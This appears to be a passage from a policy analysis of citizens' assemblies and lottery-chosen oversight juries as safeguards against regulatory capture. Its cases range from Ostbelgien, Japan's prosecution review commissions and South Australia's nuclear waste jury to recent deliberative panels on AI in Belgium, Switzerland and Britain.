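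Velghe and colleagues, who have observed the system since its conception, give a more favourable account of the follow-up. In January 2025 they reported that the Council was increasingly active. It regularly arranged informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, they wrote, and its representatives sat in on committee meetings. The pandemic disrupted the Council's early years, and the Council may have grown more confident since 2023. A few energetic members may also be doing most of this work, as happened in the earlier meetings with parliament.

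### Whether to make a body permanent

A one-off body gives lobbyists very little time to get to know its members, but it cannot defend its own recommendations. A standing body can, which makes it worth capturing, and its members and staff stay long enough for lobbyists to identify and cultivate them.

Rotation protects the Ostbelgien Council's members fairly well. If all 24 vote, a lobby needs 16 votes to choose the question and nine to block one. Under the original rules, a lobby that won over all eight newcomers in one draw would still have been one vote short of blocking a question. It would have had to wait six months for the next draw, and its influence might have been discovered by then. However, the lottery is weakened by drawing only on former assembly members. Seven assemblies of 25 to 50 people provide a pool of 175 to 350, small enough that a patient lobby could get to know the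 people in it.

The secretariat is easier to capture than the Council. A lobby that could influence the list of experts would not need any votes on the Council. Rotation makes this worse, as Landa and Pevnick would expect, because only the staff remember how things work. The secretariat answers to parliament as well as to the Council, and the employee whom Junius interviewed found this double supervision reassuring. But it also means that parliament's own employees check whether parliament has kept its word.

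Some of this is easy to improve. The Council could ask a university or the opposing interest groups for a rival list of experts to compare with the secretariat's. It could have its own employee, whom parliament could not dismiss, to do the follow-up. Higher fees would let members work more than one evening a month, but would also attract more people who want the money.

Brussels has tried to solve the problem of follow-up by including politicians in the deliberations. Its mixed committees have 12 to 15 members of parliament and 36 to 45 residents chosen by lot. The minister must explain the response to their recommendations within six months, and the parliamentary committee must do so within nine. Politicians who helped to write a recommendation have a reason to defend it later. But they also have party loyalties and more practice at debating than the residents, so including them brings back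 some of the influences that the lottery was supposed to exclude.

Governments have made citizens' deliberation permanent in different ways. Paris has a standing citizens' assembly, the Austrian province of Vorarlberg has a regular citizens' council, and Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before any constitutional amendment. Escobar and Elstub argue that writing such bodies into parliamentary rules reduces the risk of manipulation and neglect and lets staff learn from one assembly to the next. They support this with an example from their survey, in which the president of the German federal parliament recently dissolved the staff unit it had set up to organise citizens' assemblies. Ostbelgien's decree, by contrast, obliges parliament to keep holding assemblies, and the system survived the change of government after the 2024 election.

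For a single jury on a contested technology, limited follow-up may be enough. The convener could set aside money at the start for a dozen jurors, drawn by lot on the last day, to meet again after six months and after a year. They would compare the government's actions with their report, question the minister in public and publish marks, as the French members did, and then disband. A company would have little time to win them over, and the government would know from the start that jurors would check its actions.

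## Juries that rule on a single official decision

Bagg and the journalist Michael Schulson have proposed a citizen oversight jury that would rule only yes or no on whether a single official decision favoured a private interest. Such a verdict leaves a government little room to accept only the parts it likes. No government is known to have run a full oversight jury, so the case for it rests on argument and on the record of a few similar bodies.

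### How the jury would work

Schulson and Bagg's *Give Political Power to Ordinary People* (2019) uses company mergers as its main example. If the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, approved a merger worth more than $1 billion, the case would automatically go to a jury. The jurors would hear both sides, then approve the merger, reject it or send it back to the commission. Bagg's later paper adds that an outside group with a legal right to appeal could also trigger a jury review.

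Jurors would be chosen by lottery from the whole population and would have to serve for the entire process, which would last a few days to a few weeks. In a comment on the Equality by Lot post *Sortition needs to become part of mainstream U.S. political discourse* (2019), a reader warns that a small or voluntary jury could over-represent antitrust activists.

The law creating the jury would fix its question and the burden of proof, and Bagg would vary both with the subject. For defence contracts, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning firm had manipulated officials, so a jury would catch only gross misconduct. For large mergers, they might only have to show some harm to the public interest, without proving that the firms had tried to influence anyone. A jury could then overturn an honest decision that it thought mistaken, even though such a decision would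 not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. *Would you sit on a jury to review government regulations?* (Bagg 2024) suggests a question between these extremes, which is whether drug regulators fast-tracked a medicine because it was safe and effective or because they wanted jobs with its maker.

A finding of capture could cancel the decision or start a further review by judges, experts or legislators. In his summary of the paper, Bagg expects the greatest benefit to come from deterrence, since officials who know a jury may examine their decision have more reason to make it properly.

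### Why the staff have less room to steer

Someone trying to steer a policy-writing assembly through its staff would have several opportunities, most of which an oversight jury doesn't offer.

| What somebody has to settle | Assembly that writes policy | Oversight jury |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Usually the convener | The challenger, or a threshold in the law |
| The standard for judging | Members weigh everything the public might want | The law that the officials were applying |
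| The facts | Mostly experts whom the organiser invites | Advocates for each side |
| The answer | A text drafted with staff help | Yes or no |

Oversight jurors can take the law as given, whereas an assembly asked how to regulate AI has to weigh safety against jobs, privacy and growth, and somebody has to decide which trade-offs it will discuss. Bagg adds that it is easier to recognise a violation of the public interest than to define the public interest. For example, economists may disagree about which auction of broadcasting rights would earn the state the most, but a telecommunications company that bribes the auctioneer is clearly violating the public interest.

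This advantage shrinks as the task grows. Bagg also suggests bodies that would scrutinise an entire agency for several months, and their staff would have to choose which of the agency's decisions to put before them. Even a jury with one case would need someone to act as a judge by explaining the burden of proof and ruling on what evidence the jurors may hear. That person would be an obvious target for lobbying.

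### An illustration: clearing an AI system

Suppose a law forbids companies from releasing a powerful AI system until a regulator has tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping criminals break into computer networks. The tests usually take six weeks, but the regulator clears one developer's system after nine days, and a consumer group appeals.

The jurors decide whether the regulator favoured the developer at the expense of the testing standard set by law when it cleared the system. As in civil courts, the challengers have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. They have to prove both that the regulator departed from the testing standard and that favouritism is the best explanation.

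The consumer group's lawyer argues that the jury should answer yes, and the regulator's lawyer argues that it should answer no. The state pays both. The consumer group presents the testing times for the last ten systems and a log of 14 meetings between the regulator and the developer. It also presents an email in which a manager told the testers to finish before the developer's launch date, and evidence that the manager joined the developer four months later. The regulator replies that new software ran the same tests faster, and that the manager had no part in the final decision.

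Jurors can judge much of this without technical knowledge. They can ask whether other developers got as many meetings, or whether the regulator used the new software on anyone else's system. The clearance stands unless they find bias, in which case officials who took no part in the decision should take over and restart the tests. Cancelling the clearance for good would make less sense, because a biased official can approve a safe system and the jurors have not decided whether this one is dangerous.

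Confidential evidence would be a problem for this design. The test results may contain trade secrets or explain how to misuse the system, and jurors who go home every evening could disclose them. The law could protect the information by closing the hearing, giving jurors a summary, or letting only security-cleared advocates see the originals. But summaries and cleared advocates would make jurors depend on people they could not check, and a closed hearing would lose the public scrutiny that Schulson and Bagg expect the process to attract.

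Technical evidence would be hard for the jury to avoid, because whether the regulator departed from its standard depends on whether nine days of automated testing are as good as six weeks of the older kind. Each side would call experts, and many of the best-qualified would have worked for AI companies.

The design also would not catch a regulator who honestly believed the developer's own account of the tests and cleared a dangerous system by mistake. Such a mistake is information capture, the kind of capture that a lottery does least to prevent. The jurors would have to answer no, because nobody had favoured the developer on purpose. The looser merger rule would let them answer yes, but they would then be judging the safety of an AI system after a few days of evidence.

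Finally, the law would have to delay the release until the verdict, because nobody could recall copies of the system that the public had already downloaded. An innocent company would lose several weeks to the delay.

### The nearest working relatives

Ordinary trial juries have ruled on favouritism by officials. In November 2022 a California jury found Laurie Smith, the former sheriff of Santa Clara County, guilty on six counts of misconduct. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, she had fast-tracked concealed-gun permits for powerful people and potential supporters while neglecting ordinary applications. A civil grand jury had brought the charges, and three other law offices declared a conflict of interest before San Francisco's took the case. The only penalty available at trial was removal from office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Santa Clara County sheriff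 guilty on all counts* (2022), and Smith had stepped down days earlier. The jurors could follow evidence of official favouritism, but they judged a person's conduct and did not review a regulator's ruling.

A closer example is Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions, which review prosecutors' decisions not to charge suspects. The Ministry of Justice counts 165 commissions, each with 11 members chosen by lot from the electoral register for six months. A victim can request a review, or a commission can begin one by majority vote. Members question the prosecutors, summon witnesses and take legal advice. Six votes are enough to approve the decision or call it improper, but the commission needs eight to find that the prosecutors should bring charges. Since 2009, if a commission makes that finding twice in the same case, a court appoints private lawyers to prosecute.

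Commission members mostly side with the prosecutors. According to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020), they approved nearly 80 per cent of the decisions they reviewed in 2011. By the time the article appeared, the commissions had forced nine prosecutions of 13 people under the 2009 rules, and the courts had convicted two of them. One was a small-town mayor, who was fined about $90 for assault.

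The commissions have had more effect by getting prosecutors to reconsider cases. Prosecutors brought charges in about 7 per cent of the cases that a commission asked them to reconsider between 1949 and 2001, and in 22 per cent between 2002 and 2017. This somewhat supports Bagg's hope that review will influence officials, though the article attributes the rise largely to growing concern for victims' rights. The later period also began seven years before any commission could compel a prosecution.

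The commissions faced their hardest test after the 2011 meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant. More than 1,300 residents filed a criminal complaint against 33 executives of the plant's owner, TEPCO, and government officials. In September 2013 prosecutors announced that they had moved the case to Tokyo, and a few hours later that they would charge nobody. They cited practical reasons for the move, such as the executives living in Tokyo, but the article argues that they wanted to keep Fukushima's citizens from reviewing the decision not to charge. Two commissions of Tokyo residents in turn overruled the prosecutors anyway, and court-appointed lawyers indicted three former executives in 2016. Still, the move shows that officials can influence a lottery by choosing the pool, so a law should settle where jurors will come from before any dispute arises.

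The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. One died in 2024, and the acquittals of the other two became final in March 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025). Prosecutors said the result proved them right. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* argues that the trial was still worthwhile because it revealed facts the public had not known. But the defendants spent years under criminal charges. A mistaken oversight jury would harm individuals less, because it would reopen a decision rather than put anyone on trial.

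In *Citizen Tax Juries*, the political theorist Gordon Arlen (2021) goes further than Bagg and proposes juries for private conduct, so that wealthy individuals and multinational companies would answer to ordinary citizens for avoiding tax. Much of this avoidance is legal, so criminal courts cannot punish it. But jurors judging legal conduct would have to decide more of the standard themselves, and whoever guided them would gain some of the influence that Bagg's design is meant to remove.

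### How the design could fail

Trial juries often hear complicated scientific evidence, and critics doubt that they understand it. Bagg considers this criticism "overstated at best", citing a 2005 article by the jury researcher Neil Vidmar. The comparison with trials is fair but limited, because trial jurors have a judge and strict rules of evidence to help them. The TEPCO case provides little evidence either way. Two commissions thought the evidence deserved a trial, and three professional judges thought it too weak for a conviction, partly because they doubted a 2002 forecast of large tsunamis. Both could be right, since a conviction requires more proof than a charge.

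A company that cannot reach the jurors can still lobby over the law that creates the jury. It could ask for a burden of proof that challengers can almost never meet, or a review threshold just above the size of its usual deals. The officials under review also have an interest in the rules. When Japan set up its commissions in 1948, most prosecutors thought the commissions would serve their interests better than American-style grand juries, because the commissions could not review decisions to bring charges.

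To guard against tampering, Bagg would rely on the courts' methods, such as keeping jurors anonymous. A high voting threshold would make bribery cheaper, since four of 11 members could block a verdict that needs eight votes. Goodman, in *Prosecution Review Commissions, the Public Interest, and the Rights of the Accused*, objects that the Japanese system exposes ordinary citizens to possible retribution and gives them a power to prosecute that nobody can review.

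Bagg worries most that a jury would become one more body able to block decisions, and so protect the status quo. How serious this is depends partly on what triggers a jury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials make 1,000 decisions above the threshold and 50 of them result from capture. Juries detect 80 per cent of the captured decisions but wrongly condemn 10 per cent of the honest ones. If every decision goes to a jury, juries will overturn 40 captured decisions and 95 honest ones. If juries instead hear only the 60 decisions that challengers appeal, 30 of which are captured, they will overturn fewer captured decisions, 24, but only three honest ones.

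An appeal system works this well only if the challengers choose their cases carefully. It could also serve industry if a company facing a strict ruling were allowed to claim that officials had favoured its rival. The merger jury avoids this by reviewing only approvals, but this means it can only make mergers harder. Schulson and Bagg admit that juries will sometimes make bad decisions, and they want cities and states to try them before the federal government does.

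### Lay boards without a lottery

Residents of several Californian cities already examine police surveillance technology, but they sit on standing boards that advise elected councils. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats for representatives of the city's districts, the council and the mayor. Two were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

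The commission has had trouble getting information. In 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city as a private individual over police records he had requested two years earlier (The Oaklandside, *Lauded as a national model*, 2021). In October 2025 the commission voted four to two against a $2.25 million surveillance contract with Flock Safety. A council committee rejected the deal the following month (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025), but in December the full council voted to expand the police camera network (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025).

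That vote does not prove capture, since an elected council may weigh crime against privacy differently from its advisers. An oversight jury could have overturned it only by finding that the council had favoured the vendor. Choosing commission members by lottery, though, would have prevented a dispute over who sits on the commission. When the mayor nominated two new members in 2026, a resident objected in a comment on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* that both worked for the same company and one was the other's superior. The council has also refused to reappoint two members of the separate police commission, although a selection panel had twice backed them unanimously, according to Oakland North's *City council accused of undermining police commission* (2025).

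In January 2026, members resigned from Berkeley's police oversight board, complaining of "the consistent pattern of reversals", late information and abandoned policies (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026). They accepted that the board could only advise. A binding verdict would have protected them from being overruled, but jurors would still need the power to demand documents.

The boards offer some evidence that lay people can handle technical questions. In March, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) analysed the risks of buying all the city's police surveillance equipment from one supplier. It concluded that an outage or policy change at that company could disable several systems at once, and that relying on one supplier would make it harder for the city to negotiate privacy protections or conduct independent audits.

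A standing board can also follow a technology after its approval, which a jury that disbands after its ruling cannot do. According to draft minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026), police told the commission in July 2026 that a regional agency had searched the city's Flock data 374 times in about a year. The minutes also record that 226 of those searches related to the federal firearms bureau and that the city had revoked the agency's access.

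The boards oversee far more technologies than a jury could. In April 2026 the seven members of San Diego's board were deciding how to review 54 police technologies, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Giving each technology its own jury of 25 would take 1,350 residents, so a city would have to save juries for the few decisions that people seriously contest.

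## What has been tried on technology, and what came of it

Citizen oversight juries are still a proposal, but advisory mini-publics have considered new technologies since the 1980s. To judge whether such a panel resists capture, it helps to know who wanted which answer before the panel met.

### Gene technology in Denmark and India

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technology, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament then left animal gene technology out of its first biotechnology research programme, as the citizens on the panel had wanted. The Board served the legislature and did not promote the technology, so it had little reason to steer the panel. But it depended on public money. The government withdrew its funding in 2011, and the Board has continued as a private non-profit foundation.

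A jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had more powerful opponents. In its plan for farming, Vision 2020, the state government foresaw larger mechanised farms, genetically modified crops and far fewer people living off the land. The World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) supported the state's reforms. In mid-2001 a coalition of local groups and two British research institutes organised the jury, called Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". The jurors were mostly women from small farms, many from the lowest castes and indigenous communities. They watched videos of three possible futures, questioned witnesses from government and industry, and rejected both the modified crops and the plan to move people off the land.

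When the institutes published the verdict in 2002, DFID's India office complained to them that the exercise was biased. It had a point about the selection, since the organisers had picked jurors from the groups with most to lose instead of holding a lottery. Some of the local organisers also already opposed Vision 2020. But DFID was defending a programme it supported, and it helped to fund both institutes. Even when nobody can bribe the jurors, the organisations that publish their verdict may depend on grants from the people the jury criticises.

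### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia consider storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. It expected the storage to earn the state billions of dollars. The premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested, and his government ran a large consultation called Get to Know Nuclear. The consultation ended with a jury of 328 people, who picked many of their own witnesses.

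The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit that promotes citizens' juries, recruited the jurors and oversaw the design. A smaller jury of 52 people met in July to decide which parts of the commission's report the whole state should discuss. According to South Australian Hansard's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), officials then visited 120 places and gathered the views of more than 50,000 people. The larger jury met for six days over three weekends, heard more than 100 witnesses and reported on 6 November. It was asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could pursue the idea. The words "if any" allowed jurors to reject the whole project, unlike the European Commission's question about virtual worlds.

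A majority said no, and a minority report supported further investigation. Jurors distrusted the commission's economic modelling and doubted that the government could run such a site. They also gave great weight to Aboriginal people's opposition, although Carson, who was newDemocracy's research director, believes in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous.

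Both sides accused the organisers of bias. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) cites a juror who described a blunt attempt to control which witnesses were chosen, against the published rules, and to suppress objections. Carson does not accept that the organisers wanted the jury to say yes, but she concedes that much of the government's publicity seemed to promote one answer. Jurors brought this publicity to the sessions as proof that the government had already decided.

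The political scientist Haydon Manning, who appeared as a witness, made the opposite complaint in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016). He writes that an advisory group of 12 organisations compiled a list of 160 possible witnesses. By his count, five of the 12 opposed the project and only two or so supported it. Late on the second day, the organisers invited jurors to suggest more names, stuck 40 of these on a wall without biographies, and gave each juror five stickers to vote with. Some jurors put all their stickers on one name. No economist who could explain the commission's financial model was chosen. The organisers then invited the head of the commission's economic advisers, who got 12 minutes, while economists on the other side had more than 100 minutes over the day.

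Letting jurors choose witnesses kept the government from controlling the evidence, but it also let organised jurors influence the list. Jurors could put several stickers on one name, which favoured groups that voted together. Suppose 60 allied jurors each put five stickers on the same name, while the other 268 spread theirs evenly over 200 names. The allies' candidate gets about 307 stickers and everyone else gets about seven. A rule of one sticker per name would have limited this advantage, and reserving half the witness places for each side would have reduced it further.

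Manning also suspected that people who hated nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson replies that about 5 per cent of the jurors held strong views, much the same as in the wider public. That would be only about 16 people. But a faction formed late in the process, and its members wore red dots on their name tags to mean no. Organisers noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated.

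Chance alone cannot explain the result. In a survey of 4,000 South Australians, 43 per cent supported pursuing the facility and 37 per cent opposed it. If 37 per cent of the jury pool opposed it, the probability that most of 328 randomly drawn jurors would be opponents is below one in a million. Either opponents were overrepresented in the pool or many jurors changed their minds. A modest skew would have been enough. If opponents were 1.7 times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would have made up half the pool. The organisers balanced the jury on demographic traits but not on opinions about nuclear waste.

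The number of invitations adds to this doubt. According to South Australian Hansard's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Citizens' Jury* (2017), newDemocracy sampled 25,000 addresses for the small jury and only 10,000 for the large one. At the 4 per cent acceptance rate typical of such bodies, 10,000 letters would produce about 400 volunteers for more than 300 seats. A lottery that turns away so few volunteers can do little to correct imbalances among them. Some members of the small jury returned for the large one, which would have eased the shortage slightly.

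None of this makes the verdict wrong. The timetable was also poor, with six months allowed for a consultation that Carson thinks needed two years. Sessions ran late, which cut into the time for writing, and opening speakers described how the royal commission had worked before explaining what the state would build. The rush mainly harmed the government, which already seemed to want a yes, by making jurors more suspicious of it.

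On 15 November Weatherill told parliament that the jury had clearly opposed the proposal "in its current form", but that the survey showed more people for it than against. He ruled out changing the law for the time being and proposed a referendum, on condition that the opposition restored the support it had withdrawn the week before. A convener with both a jury's verdict and a survey can emphasise whichever suits it. The survey recorded the views of people who had not heard the evidence, whereas the jurors had heard it but may have been a skewed group.

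The referendum never took place. In June 2017 Weatherill called the plan "dead" (The New Daily, *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all*, 2017), though he said he did not regret the jury (Richardson, *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*, 2017). The opposition withdrew in the week after the verdict, so the jury probably influenced it, but the party may also have wanted to avoid an unpopular policy before an election. That November, Weatherill told parliament that his department had budgeted nothing for citizens' juries in 2017–18 or the years covered by its forward estimates (South Australian Hansard, *Citizens' Juries*, 2017). He gave no reason, and other departments could still hold juries, but a government that dislikes one jury's verdict can easily avoid convening another.

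### Three AI panels in Belgium and Switzerland

No AI panel has faced a decision as concrete as South Australia's. The Belgian government convened 60 citizens in 2024, while it held the EU presidency, but had no proposal for them to accept or reject. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 of the 16,200 people invited (about 6 per cent) were interested. A third of the chosen members were aged 16 to 24. They met on three weekends between February and April and were due to present their conclusions on 25 May.

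The organisers let the citizens choose the topics, and the citizens chose six broad areas: the environment, defence and security, health, the EU's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and the media. Letting citizens choose prevents a convener from excluding an awkward subject. But the panel had six days for six areas, or one day for each, including the time for learning about AI, which makes detailed demands unlikely. The panel was not meant to feed directly into legislation. One organiser, Maarten Demarsin, said it would be an "amazing success" if the EU considered the findings in its strategic agenda on AI, or if a later presidency held its own assembly.

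The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had more detailed results. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva, and the Demoscan association designed and ran the meetings. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the survey sent with the invitation, 177 were willing to attend for four days. An algorithm picked 40 of them, balancing age, sex, education and political position as closely as possible.

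Of all survey respondents, 44 per cent had a higher education degree, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final panel. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of respondents, 7 per cent of volunteers and 8 per cent of the panel. Selection therefore overcorrected the imbalance in education but barely changed the political one. The survey does not show how the other 6,266 people who received a letter differed from those who responded, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off.

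The 40 citizens met over two weekends in November 2025 and reported in February 2026. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, but the English list has only 19, nine addressed to society at large and ten to policymakers. No public authority commissioned the assembly, so none had a duty to reply.

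The panel also asked for lasting public funding for AI research. Its examples included EPFL itself and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. An EPFL professor on the organising team had given the introductory talk on the first day, covering open models and Swiss initiatives, and spoke again on the second. The other speakers the report names were two members of parliament and a representative of CH++, a Swiss technology association. The report does not mention opposing advocates.

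This is a plausible but weak case of influence through information. Before anyone heard the professor, 57 per cent of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies, so the panel might have wanted to fund universities anyway. It also demanded measures that an AI centre would probably not have chosen for itself, such as strict audits. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people may not notice gentle steering, as the charity experiment with AI facilitators suggests. Participants also left with a more favourable view of AI. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the cause was the evidence, the people presenting it or four pleasant days on campus.

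In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its preamble, the panel calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions alone, but none of the listed proposals deals specifically with losing control of advanced systems. The panel had many other subjects to cover, and its members may have thought an AI office and audits were enough.

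*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a convener narrowing the discussion, and the conveners wrote it themselves. It describes a jury in Brussels on an imaginary AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. The conveners recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns and chose 20 of them by lottery. Only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

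The researchers, who belonged to a project on automated energy sharing, told the facilitators early on to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose at all. One juror noticed and complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jury heard two experts, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Members of local energy-sharing groups could in principle have appeared too, but the researchers left them out because of logistics and their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

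The jurors produced seven principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's basic needs and must not cut anyone off without checking the situation first. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles the abstract ethical guidelines that experts write, which their jury was supposed to improve on. They also report that nobody could answer the jurors' questions about how the system would work and what data it would use, because the system did not exist.

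No company pressured this jury, and the researchers had good intentions, but the project's purpose alone ruled out the answer that would have made the project unnecessary. This kind of narrowing is hard to detect from a final report, which lists only what jurors recommended. Publishing the facilitators' instructions with the report would expose it.

### When an "assembly" is not a citizens' assembly

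In June 2026 the University of Edinburgh published recommendations on AI from what it called a stakeholder assembly. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event for 99 people from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The event took place in March, according to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. It was a structured consultation that included organisations with an interest in AI, so its results cannot show what a cross-section of the public would think.

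One of its main recommendations was that the British government should set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is a leading advocate of such bodies. Another recommendation was long-term public funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts, to match its official status. As in Switzerland, a university convened a discussion of AI and received a recommendation that would benefit it. This is a good reason to have someone other than a university convene a panel when public research funding is on the agenda, although two cases do not establish a pattern and universities do need money for research.

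### Panels closer to a law or regulator

In Ireland, the health platform IPPOSI, which brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, convened 24 people from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. They made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation and a principle that AI should always work alongside humans (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). They also called AI a "defining opportunity" for the country. The jurors asked for regulation even though industry was part of the convening body, but companies often accept regulation in healthcare because patients and doctors will not trust unregulated products.

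An Irish parliamentary committee has since asked for a full citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology. RTÉ reported that the request was among 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fine Gael is one of the governing parties, but only the government can call an assembly.

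Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was preparing guidance on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record electrical signals from the brain and nervous system or send signals to them, and asked the innovation charity Nesta to run a jury. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that 20 people attended three online sessions over two weeks in March 2026. The jurors supported medical and safety uses, such as detecting tired drivers, but strongly opposed employers monitoring workers' concentration. They doubted that anyone could define normal brain activity fairly, and thought few employees would feel free to refuse.

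A regulator that is already writing guidance can use such advice without waiting for parliament, but the jurors' largest demand, a new legal category for brain data, would need a change in the law. The jury did not propose a ban on neurotechnology. It had been asked how to make the most of the benefits while managing the risks, a question that, like the one about virtual worlds, assumed the technology would go ahead.

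Taiwan has the clearest link between a mini-public on technology and a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people spent a day discussing online fraud and false information in small video groups. They strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share responsibility for losses from scams. A law passed that July included similar duties. These measures would cost the platforms money, so the panel did oppose industry. But the ministry also wanted tougher rules, and fake advertisements had already made fraud a major political issue. The discussion probably made the law easier to pass, but it may not have been the reason for it.

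Canada came close to a similar result. Its Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, held between 2020 and 2022, recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson's office, openness about algorithmic decisions and better protection against disinformation. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the assemblies built trust and agreement across party lines, though its contributor on Canada, Peter MacLeod, heads MASS LBP, the firm that ran them. In February 2024 the government introduced an online harms bill that would have created a digital safety commission and an ombudsperson, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The bill closely resembled the assemblies' recommendations, but the government could have got the idea from European countries, which already had regulators of this kind.

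The European Commission's latest panel, on democratic resilience, finished in November 2026. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*. AI was one of many topics, alongside social media, education and inequality. The Commission plans to use the results to build on its European Democracy Shield, a policy it had presented a year earlier. Because the policy already existed, the panel had more room to adjust it than to question it.

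### Time, cost and effect

Conveners publish their recommendations more readily than what they spent. The EPFL AI Center names two funders, itself and the Mercator foundation, but gives no total. In South Australia, the royal commission cost A$7.2 million, according to Carson. Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016) quotes the opposition leader's complaint that the cost of the consultation had almost doubled in four months, but he was attacking the project.

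The panels can be roughly compared by juror-days, meaning jurors multiplied by days attended. At typical American rates, with ten people to a table, facilitation costs $150 to $300 per juror-day. The table applies this rate to the panels whose number of full days is known. These estimates cover only facilitation, not recruitment, travel, venues, jurors' pay or staff.

| Exercise | Size and length | Estimated facilitation cost | Time to report | Did a recommendation become a rule? |
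|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, nuclear waste, 2016 | 328 people, 6 days | $295,000–590,000 | 6 months from the royal commission's report | No rule needed; the plan was dropped |
| Belgian EU presidency, AI, 2024 | 60 people, 6 days | $54,000–108,000 | 3 months from first session | Not designed to |
| Taiwan, online fraud, 2024 | About 450 people, 1 day | Software moderated | Law followed in 4 months | Yes, in similar form |
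| Ireland, AI in healthcare, 2024 | 24 people, September to December | – | About 5 months from first session | None known |
| French-speaking Switzerland, AI, 2025 | 40 people, 4 days | $24,000–48,000 | 3 months from first session | None known |
| Brussels, AI and electricity | 14, 12 and 9 people on 3 days | $5,000–10,000 | Paper published in 2026 | No; the system is imaginary |
| Britain, neurotechnology, 2026 | 20 people, 3 online sessions | – | Within 9 months | Meant to inform guidance |
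| EU, democratic resilience, 2026 | 150 people, 3 sessions | – | 3 months from first session | Too recent to tell |

Most of these times leave out recruiting members and preparing evidence, which can take longer than the sessions. South Australia's six months included more of this work, and its organisers thought the schedule was far too short. Even three months is slow compared with how often AI companies release models, so a panel can more easily set general rules than judge a particular model.

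The scale of a panel had little to do with its effect. Taiwan's participants met for one day and a law followed within months, while Belgium's met for six days when there was no law to influence. A panel's answer is immediately useful to a government that is already drafting a rule and wants to know what the public will accept.

### How often panels have defied their conveners

South Australia is the only clear case here of a panel rejecting an idea its own convener was pursuing. The Danish parliament had not settled its position in 1987. The Prajateerpu jury defied a state government and its donors, but the verdict pleased several of the jury's organisers. Taiwan's participants opposed the platforms and agreed with the ministry. In Brussels, the researchers had ruled out the most defiant answer in advance.

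A fair test requires a convener that openly favours one answer but lets the panel choose another. Britain's 2007 consultation on nuclear power met both conditions, and more participants supported the government than opposed it, but they had read slanted handouts. If we count it anyway, panels have defied their conveners in one case out of two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1 to 99 per cent, so the record is compatible with panels defying their conveners almost always or almost never.

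The publicly known cases are also a favourable sample, because governments can avoid convening a jury when they expect it to say no. Organisers write most of the reports and have an interest in making the process look good. Carson's review of the South Australian case lists many mistakes, and the Brussels researchers criticised their own design in detail, but a firm hoping for another contract has less freedom to criticise its own work.

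South Australia's jurors also had help from experienced opponents of the waste project, which other panels might lack. Business and mining groups wanted the project, but environmental organisations, trade unions and an Aboriginal corporation opposed it, and all of these sat on the group that suggested witnesses. The jurors could hear a well-prepared case against the government and its allies from people who had campaigned on nuclear issues for years. A panel without such opponents would have to discover most of the objections for itself in a few days.

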